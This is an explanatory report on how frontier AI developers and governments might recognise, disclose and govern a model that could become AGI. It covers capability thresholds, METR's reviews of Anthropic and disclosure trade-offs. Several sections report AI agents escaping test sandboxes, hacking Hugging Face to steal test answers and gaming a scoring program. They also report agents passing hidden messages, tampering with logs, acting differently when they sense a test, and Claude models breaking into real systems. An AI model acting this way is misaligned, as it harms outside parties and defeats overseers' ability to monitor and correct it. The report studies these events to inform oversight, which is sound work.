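# How AI developers and governments would respond to a model that might become AGI

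## The decision and who has to make it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies have said they intend to build it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known of the *frontier developers*, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Well before it has AGI, one of these companies may find that it has a *candidate model*, which its developer or informed outsiders think could plausibly become AGI with more training, better tools or AI-driven research. The company's leaders then have to decide whom to tell and whether to keep developing the model. Rival companies and governments have to decide how to respond once they learn of the model or suspect it exists.

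The matter became practical in 2026. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published in late November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people there were arguing over whether to release such models, or to train new ones at all. According to Mills, the models did not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. That is a higher bar than AGI, so the article does not establish how close the models are to AGI.

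### What developers mean by AGI

In a 1997 work on international security, Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" for systems usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists his definition alongside later ones. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work.

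OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels instead of a single threshold, starting with systems that match an unskilled person. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has something more demanding in mind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that he pictures a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", perhaps 50 million of them, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

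These differences could decide a real case. Suppose a model can do the work of most office professions but remembers nothing it learned last week. It might well meet OpenAI's definition, which is based on economic value. It would fall short of the one in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, including memory. GPT-5, now well behind the frontier, scored 57% on that paper's scale in October 2025, but the scale still shows how a high average can hide a serious gap. OpenAI's wording is also loose. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that it does not specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means. The policy researcher Helen Toner points to another disagreement, over whether the important thing is doing valuable work or learning new things as efficiently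 as people do.

It also matters who applies the definition. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), any definition based on performance has a weakness because the party making the claim also chooses the tasks. Sometimes people claim AGI without naming any tasks. On 6 September Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", apparently about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* opens with this exchange. President Trump has since ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "AI", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, so the phrase in a US government document now implies nothing about how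 capable a system is.

### Three routes to AGI

The most obvious way for a model to become AGI is more training. Training sets a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. A developer can train a larger successor from scratch, starting with a long stage called pretraining. It can also keep training its existing model by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for passing tests. The gains can come in jumps. Anthropic described a "striking leap" in test scores from Claude Opus 4.6 to its next frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview. On its page for *Project Glasswing*, which gave selected organisations early access to the new model, the company attributed the model's skill at finding software flaws to its broader ability with code. Amodei has argued that if progress keeps to its ten-year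 trend, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years, though he called the trend's continuation "not certain". That caution matters because a model can improve on every test and still have one disabling weakness.

Better tools can let a system do more without changing its weights. Engineers turn a model into an *agent* by letting it pursue a goal over many steps with a web browser, a code editor or other software. They can also give it stored notes to make up for a poor memory, and set many copies to work as a team. Such teams might do things nobody asked them to do. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) recounts how two OpenAI models got out of a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their own test. The breach is strong evidence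 of persistence and skill at hacking, but weaker evidence of general ability.

The third route is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. Anthropic's researchers wrote in June that Claude models were already producing the large majority of the code added to the company's codebase. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of this. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of its share of research, though, since somebody still has to choose what to try and judge whether it worked. In a July open letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, staff at the leading companies said the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody could easily predict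 how much that would speed up progress.

The route to AGI affects when the decision arises and who makes it. A large training run has a budget, a start date and someone who approves it, but a better set of tools may not need senior approval. AI-driven research happens through *internal deployment*, a developer's own use of a model it has not released, including to build the next model. A company could therefore withhold a candidate model from every customer without slowing its progress towards AGI.

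### Deciding before anyone knows

No one can be sure in advance that a particular model will become AGI. The surest way to find out is to train it further, give it better tools, or have it work on its successor, and these are the steps the developer must decide whether to take. A developer that won't stop until it has proof has therefore, in effect, decided to continue.

Some precautions also have to be in place before training, because better security is of little use once someone has stolen a copy of the weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and to improve alignment, the work of giving a model the aims its developers intend.

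The possible mistakes differ greatly in how much harm they would do. A developer that holds back a model which would have stalled anyway loses revenue and some of its *lead*, the time a rival would need to match the front-runner's current capability. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Continuing is worse if the model turns out to be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, because the harm then reaches people who had no part in the choice. Amodei feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face breach, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. This is one executive's forecast, and he offered no calculation for it, but even a modest chance of such an outcome would outweigh a six-week delay.

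There is a case for deciding late. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He believes researchers can learn a lot from today's models. If he is right, extra research time becomes most useful just as the models become risky to work with, and recursive self-improvement would shorten the period in which both are true.

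### Who controls what

Company leaders have the most direct control. They set computing budgets, start and stop training runs, and decide who may use a model. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and cut off its own researchers' access. A board can typically replace the chief executive, but that is a crude way to control particular decisions, and the board depends on executives for much of what it knows. Staff can decide whether to keep working and whether to share what they know. More than 1,200 of them signed the July letter, which asked Washington to help create ways to slow AI development. The researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

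Outside evaluators make their own judgement and, where their terms allow, decide whether to publish it. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison slightly overstates the evaluators' authority, since bank supervisors are backed by a regulator, while Anthropic's evaluators are there because Anthropic chose to let them in.

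Heads of government can issue orders, negotiate with other states and put pressure on companies. In June, Trump signed an order giving the government access to the most advanced models 30 days before release, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. In September he gathered six companies to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page promise of self-regulation that he called "morally binding". New laws have to go through the legislature. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects a push for them once Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January, but little enthusiasm from the White House.

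Security agencies hold intelligence about threats and rivals' progress, and their assessments can prompt other departments to act. In the United States, the Commerce Department has so far been the one to act. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). The department can also restrict exports. On 12 June it told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this use of export law as unprecedented. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Two days earlier, its chief executive, Amodei, had called for a legal power to block dangerous deployments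 (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) repeated that view but objected that this order followed no transparent statutory process.

Such disputes can end up in court. Judges can suspend or uphold a government order, and they can rule on whether competitors who agree to slow down have broken competition law. But they have to wait for somebody to bring a case, so they are slow compared with a model that improves every month.

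Rivals have no say over the candidate model, but they affect how much its developer would lose by holding it back. The prisoner's dilemma in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is that each company may do best by continuing, whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer a joint slowdown. Competition with China limits how far even a joint slowdown can go. Amodei argues that if American companies lose more time than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, found no comparable change of heart among Chinese developers.

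### The choices in order

1. Recognise: judge from incomplete evidence whether the model is a candidate for AGI.
2. Tell or conceal: decide whether staff, the board, the government, rivals and the public learn of it, and when.
3. Hold or go on: train the model further, use it only internally, release it, lock it away or destroy it.
4. Weigh rivals: estimate how soon someone else will have a similar model, and how much that should count.
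5. Use state power: decide, as a government, whether to inspect, restrict, fund or take over the work.
6. Agree limits: settle with other companies or states on how fast to go and how to check compliance.
7. Join forces: set up a *joint project*, in which developers or states that would otherwise compete pool their computing power, staff or control over a model.

Events need not follow this order. The Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after Anthropic had released them, and a company may well think about its rivals first.

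### Pacing, pause and shutdown

*Pacing* means slowing capability gains without stopping training. A *pause* stops training or deployment for a set time or until a stated condition is met. A *shutdown* ends work on a model or class of models, with no plan to resume. People who want one of these often oppose another. Amodei (2026) argues for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI.

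The effect of a pause depends on what it stops. Anthropic's six-week delay paused the company's preparation of one model and slowed the industry slightly, if at all. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances the frontier and using it for research to improve later models, which slows recursive self-improvement slightly but does not pause training. The June directive paused deployment until the government lifted its controls, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. OpenAI's locked-away prototype is harder to classify, since a company that has encrypted a model can usually decrypt it. Keeping a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds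 necessary*), need not slow development at all.

### The main events of 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from general release. | Willison |
| Early May | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to government testing before release. | GigaLaw |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on early government access to advanced models. | WIRED |
| 10 June | Amodei calls for a legal power to block dangerous deployments. | Axios |
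| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic disables both. | Anthropic |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions. | Washington Examiner |
| By 28 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face. | Nolan |
| 28 July | More than 1,200 AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier". | Nolan |
| 6 September | Huang declares that AGI has arrived. | Forrester |
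| 12 September | Amodei calls for pacing; Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agree. | Berkowitz |
| September | The White House announces an AI incident hotline with China. | Amodei |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. | Basu |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress. | Stanton |
| 24 November | Axios reports staff fears about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. | Mills |
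| 30 November | Amodei publishes his second essay on pacing and reveals the training delay. | Lotz |

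## Recognising the model from uncertain evidence

No test can determine in advance whether a model will become AGI, so a developer's leaders have to judge from four kinds of indirect evidence: the model's general ability, the length of the tasks it can finish alone, the pace of the company's own research and the model's behaviour in safety tests. All four leave gaps, some of which grow as models improve.

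### What a developer can measure

Developers test their models on hundreds of benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A capability index combines the results into one score, so that researchers can compare models over time. The research group Epoch AI designed a well-known index, and Anthropic keeps its own version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's version had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions about the tasks' difficulty, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An index also covers only work that somebody can specify clearly and grade. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text, doesn't require anyone to choose tasks and might suit rival developers as a shared measure,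 but it is less closely related to useful work.

A second measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Evaluators measure a task's length by estimating how long skilled people need to do it. The measure requires tasks hard enough for the model to fail, and these are running out. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. Outside evaluators who run out of hard tasks depend more on what the developer gives them. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including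 scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview.

The speed of the developer's own research bears most directly on recursive self-improvement, but it is hard to measure. Brinsa reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned an earlier staff survey, asking how Anthropic worded the question and how long staff spent answering it. Controlled trials, in which programmers do some tasks with AI and some without, should be more reliable. But METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that these trials have also had problems, because many programmers no longer want to work without AI.

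Even an accurate figure for personal productivity would not tell us how fast the whole company works. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as choosing the experiment. Instant coding would then only double their output. A commenter discussing this point under a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, wrote that easier coding let their team test more product ideas, but that good ideas turned up about as often as before.

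Safety tests show how a model acts when it meets an obstacle. The UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Results like these help a developer judge how dangerous a candidate for AGI would be, but they are weaker evidence of whether a model is a candidate at all, because models of any strength can behave recklessly or well.

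### Thresholds for automated AI research

Frontier developers have tried to decide in advance how much of this evidence is enough. Their safety policies set *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability that call for stronger precautions. The thresholds below concern the automation of AI research, and none of them defines AGI.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research. Doubling that pace means making two years'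 progress in one, so if better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply a developer's effective resources by 9 in a year, they would multiply them by 81 in a year at double the pace.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final judgement on whether a model has crossed the threshold. If they decide it has, and the public risk report leaves out information that an outsider would need to assess the danger, Anthropic must give at least one external reviewer a nearly complete copy. It asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. Separately, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an unreleased model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than any model it has already analysed in public.

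OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI runs automated tests first and examines a model more closely if it scores high enough. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. At "Critical", OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even for a model it never plans to release. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remained the basis of its approach to the most serious risks.

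The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company never defines a superhuman research scientist. It adds that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for every other tracked category of risk but none for self-improvement.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels. A model reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The company runs regular tests meant to give warning before a model reaches either level, and its internal safety councils review the response. The company also expects a written safety case before large-scale internal deployment.

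The same model could cross the threshold in one of these policies but not in another. Suppose AI has sped up a company's research to 1.9 times its old pace. That is just short of Anthropic's doubling and far short of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, but it may already count as "substantially" faster under Google DeepMind's wording. The baselines also differ, so an outsider can't compare two companies' statements that they have not crossed a threshold without checking what each company measured.

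### What METR found at Anthropic

The fullest outside check of such a judgement concerns Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models were scoring near the top of its best tests.

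METR reviewed the part on misalignment first. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July, as Anthropic had concluded, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume. Their conclusion offers little reassurance to a company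 with a candidate model, because a safety case that rests on limited ability gets weaker as models become more capable.

METR had much better access for its second review, which covered automated research. Between August and late October, it saw scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and it interviewed researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but considered it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed their early warning threshold. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

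By October 2026, most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, but Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR also published its view of the July models late, on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it assessed.

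### Forecasts and doubts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", uses evidence of this kind to forecast dates. In the spring, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved director Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts only slightly earlier.

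The group felt somewhat more confident in August because it had improved its model and its evidence. Its original model used METR's measurements of time horizon on coding tasks to predict when an Automated Coder would arrive. A developer that has already considered time horizons should therefore be careful not to count such a forecast as independent evidence.

People who doubt that AGI is close can accept most of these measurements and still reject the conclusion. Benchmarks don't test the choice of which problems are worth working on, and experiments need computing power and time to run, however quickly a model writes the code. METR acknowledged that a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

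These are good reasons to distrust a precise date, but weaker reasons to dismiss a candidate model. METR found that results from newer unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely than a one-off jump. A model also doesn't need to be AGI to help researchers find whatever is missing.

### Acting on a small probability

Leaders who can't settle the question can still work out how likely serious harm must be to justify holding the model back. Let *p* be the probability that continuing would cause serious harm, *F* the loss from a needless hold and *M* the loss from a missed warning. If a hold would prevent the harm completely, the expected loss is *pM* from continuing and (1 − *p*)*F* from holding. Holding therefore has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

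The figures in this example are invented. If a needless hold costs 1 unit and a missed warning costs 50, the company should hold once the probability passes 1/51, or about 2%. Now suppose that all the directors agree on a probability of 10% but disagree about how bad a missed warning would be:

| Cost of a missed warning (invented) | Hold if the probability exceeds | Decision at 10% |
|---|---|---|
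| 5 | 17% | Go on |
| 50 | 2% | Hold |
| 500 | 0.2% | Hold |

More testing might not settle their argument, because they already agree about the model but disagree about the harm, and perhaps about whose harm counts. A director who considers only shareholders may choose 5, while one who also considers everyone outside the company may choose 500.

The threshold also depends on how much harm a hold would prevent. If a rival would probably cause the same harm anyway, so that holding prevents only a tenth of it, the threshold for the middle row rises from 2% to 17%. A low threshold would also make false alarms common. If the company held whenever the probability was just above 2%, about 49 in every 50 holds would be needless, and staff and investors might stop taking the warnings seriously long before a hold was needed.

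OpenAI has acted on uncertain evidence in one area, hacking. It had rated GPT-5.6 only "High", but announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a newer model. Under a rule like this, the company has to respond unless it can rule out the danger.

### How recognition fails

A developer can miss a threshold by changing it. In early February, Anthropic's policy still had a threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold.

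Anthropic changed the wording again in July, a week before METR judged its models. Under the new wording, a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. This is consistent with the company's aim of detecting runaway acceleration, but Anthropic's research could come to depend heavily on AI without ever triggering the threshold. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei has defended the policy's changes as necessary for flexibility.

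A vague threshold can fail even if nobody changes it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this was not "Critical", OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) also reports a narrower reading, under which the threshold might require a more severe kind of security flaw.

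Test results are also harder to interpret when a model can tell that it is being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its hacking scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, or better at noticing tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model passes a certain test 95% of the time. If a dangerous model passes only 10% of the time, a pass cuts the probability of danger to about 1%, below the 2% threshold. If a dangerous model can spot the test and passes 80% of the time, a pass cuts the probability only to about 9%, and the company should still hold.

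A model can also do harm when it wrongly believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after evaluators told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic found three of the cases in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. It discovered the fourth, which happened in January, only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

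Finally, the people who see a warning may not be the ones who decide how to respond. OpenAI's leaders ignored warnings from staff. Anthropic lets employees report breaches of its policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. But in July it narrowed the group guaranteed to see its full risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, because some of the material was sensitive. The board normally receives a report, along with the staff's criticisms, only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it.

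## Telling others or keeping it secret

A developer that thinks its model might become AGI can keep quiet about it for a long time. OpenAI had GPT-4 working internally for six months before releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), predicts that companies will keep more of their best systems internal, possibly for as long as they use them.

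Secrecy also comes in degrees. A developer can reveal that a model exists, what it can do, how it behaved in safety tests, how it was trained, or what the company plans to do with it. The developer can also share all of this with some people while telling others nothing.

### What the developer gains and loses by telling

The more staff who know about a model, the more likely someone is to catch a mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how one team noticed in late May that a test agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not realise what those agents had been doing. But telling more staff also gives thieves more people to bribe and journalists more potential sources. Stix and colleagues suggest tiers of access based on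 need, perhaps with security clearances. A company could tightly restrict access to the weights while letting many more people read the test results.

Telling the board adds little risk of a leak, because there are few directors. They can also overrule executives who are anxious about a release date, which is good for the company but bad for those executives. The White House accord calls for independent board oversight, but Basu describes its terms as deliberately light.

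Outside evaluators can check whether a developer has misjudged its model, and other people are more likely to believe them than the company. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check the company's promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. A developer that gives evaluators this access loses some control over what becomes public and shows its methods to people who may also work with its rivals. It can restrict by contract what evaluators publish and share, but each restriction makes a favourable finding less convincing.

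A government can help guard the weights against foreign spies, and it may know things about rivals that the company doesn't. Stix and colleagues propose that companies share information about their internal systems in return for energy and better security. But a company that tells the government about its model risks losing control of it, as Anthropic did for 18 days in June. If the company says nothing, it may avoid scrutiny altogether, because existing agreements on government testing apply before release and the company may never plan to release the model.

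Telling rivals can warn them of a danger they share. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during testing. A developer that wants a joint slowdown also has to give its rivals a reason to agree. But even learning only that a method works helps rivals, because they can drop their other ideas and put their money into that method.

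If the public knows, hospitals and banks can strengthen their software, and voters can press for rules while there is still time to write them. Executives may fear that markets would panic, but there is some evidence against this. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked share prospectus, which also set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. But investors can discount a general warning more easily than news that a particular model may soon be AGI.

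### The arguments over openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out the main strategic argument for secrecy in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He worried that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities would narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrived. In a hypothetical race, a company with a six-month lead could spend the four months it needs on safety work and still finish first. If openness cut its lead to two months, it would have to skip some of that work or lose the race.

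This argument depends on the leader using its lead to work on safety. If it uses the time to get further ahead instead, the public gets nothing in return for the secrecy. The argument also depends on keeping the secret from rivals, who can hire away staff or, if a state backs them, use spies. The public can do neither, so rivals could learn a badly kept secret while the public remains unaware of it.

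Companies also have a commercial motive for secrecy. Stix and colleagues point out that if the first company to reach AGI takes most of the market, selling access to its best model beforehand would help competitors catch up. They suggest that withholding information might even make the race a little less intense. But they worry that meanwhile a model that hid its real aims could work on its own successors without anyone noticing, or that a company whose AI was rapidly improving itself could gather enough economic and political power to threaten democratic institutions. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that internal systems shape later products, so the public has a stake in them even if every released model is safe.

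Fear of theft is a better reason to delay an announcement than to keep the model secret permanently. Thieves could learn from an announcement which company to target, but the company can secure the model's weights before announcing. The fear that governments will overreact is harder to judge. Officials who hear early might seize or restrict a model that would never have become AGI. But if they find out later through a leak, they have less time to think and more reason to distrust the company.

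Bostrom judged each kind of openness separately. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good both for people alive now and for future generations. He was less sure about openness about science and code, which could spread the benefits sooner but make a dangerous race more likely. For a model that might become AGI, this suggests publishing safety findings and plans while protecting the weights and training methods.

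Disclosure and secrecy are hard to separate in practice. Anthropic, for example, redacted METR's evidence on the pace of the company's research. Stix and colleagues propose "targeted transparency", which would partly avoid this problem. Before using a system internally, a company would describe the system's capabilities, test results and safeguards in a document for selected staff and government agencies. The public would have to trust those readers.

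### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models it did not intend to release. One of them, which the company calls Internal Model 1, later drove most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep many of its training agents offline and apart from one another, but they learned to leave messages in a shared software store and then to reach the internet through it. According to Sabin, a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the messages, and resumed its hacking tests, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

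The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents had already found the right answers by cheating. They kept going because they believed OpenAI's scoring program also checked their method, which it did not.

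Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. It began investigating on 19 July, after an alert about its own systems, identified its agents as the source the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. OpenAI told the public quickly once it understood what had happened, but information had moved far too slowly inside the company. When OpenAI later reviewed its training records, it found that agents had been probing their surroundings and sending unauthorised messages more and more often during a training run that contributed to the model.

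OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. The researchers found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, wrote in a summary with the same title as METR's that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs.

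These findings are good evidence of how the agents behaved but weaker evidence of how OpenAI behaved, because the investigation focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. The missed signals of May and June fell outside that period, though OpenAI described several of them in its own technical report and conceded that some could have triggered an earlier response.

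On 29 September, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the breach to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests (reprinted in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Outside researchers also told The New York Times that OpenAI had at first disregarded their reports of flaws that exposed internal messages and computer code. In The Straits Times' version of the story (2026), OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

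The reporters saw the emails, so the warnings almost certainly reached people with the power to act. Better monitoring may not have prevented the breach, since on-call staff received an alert in June and let the test continue.

OpenAI's openness has brought it legal scrutiny. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena, and attorneys general in other states had asked it to preserve documents. METR wants all companies to log such incidents and let independent investigators look for the causes of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If every company had to do this, the one that disclosed an incident first would be at less of a disadvantage.

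### What the law requires

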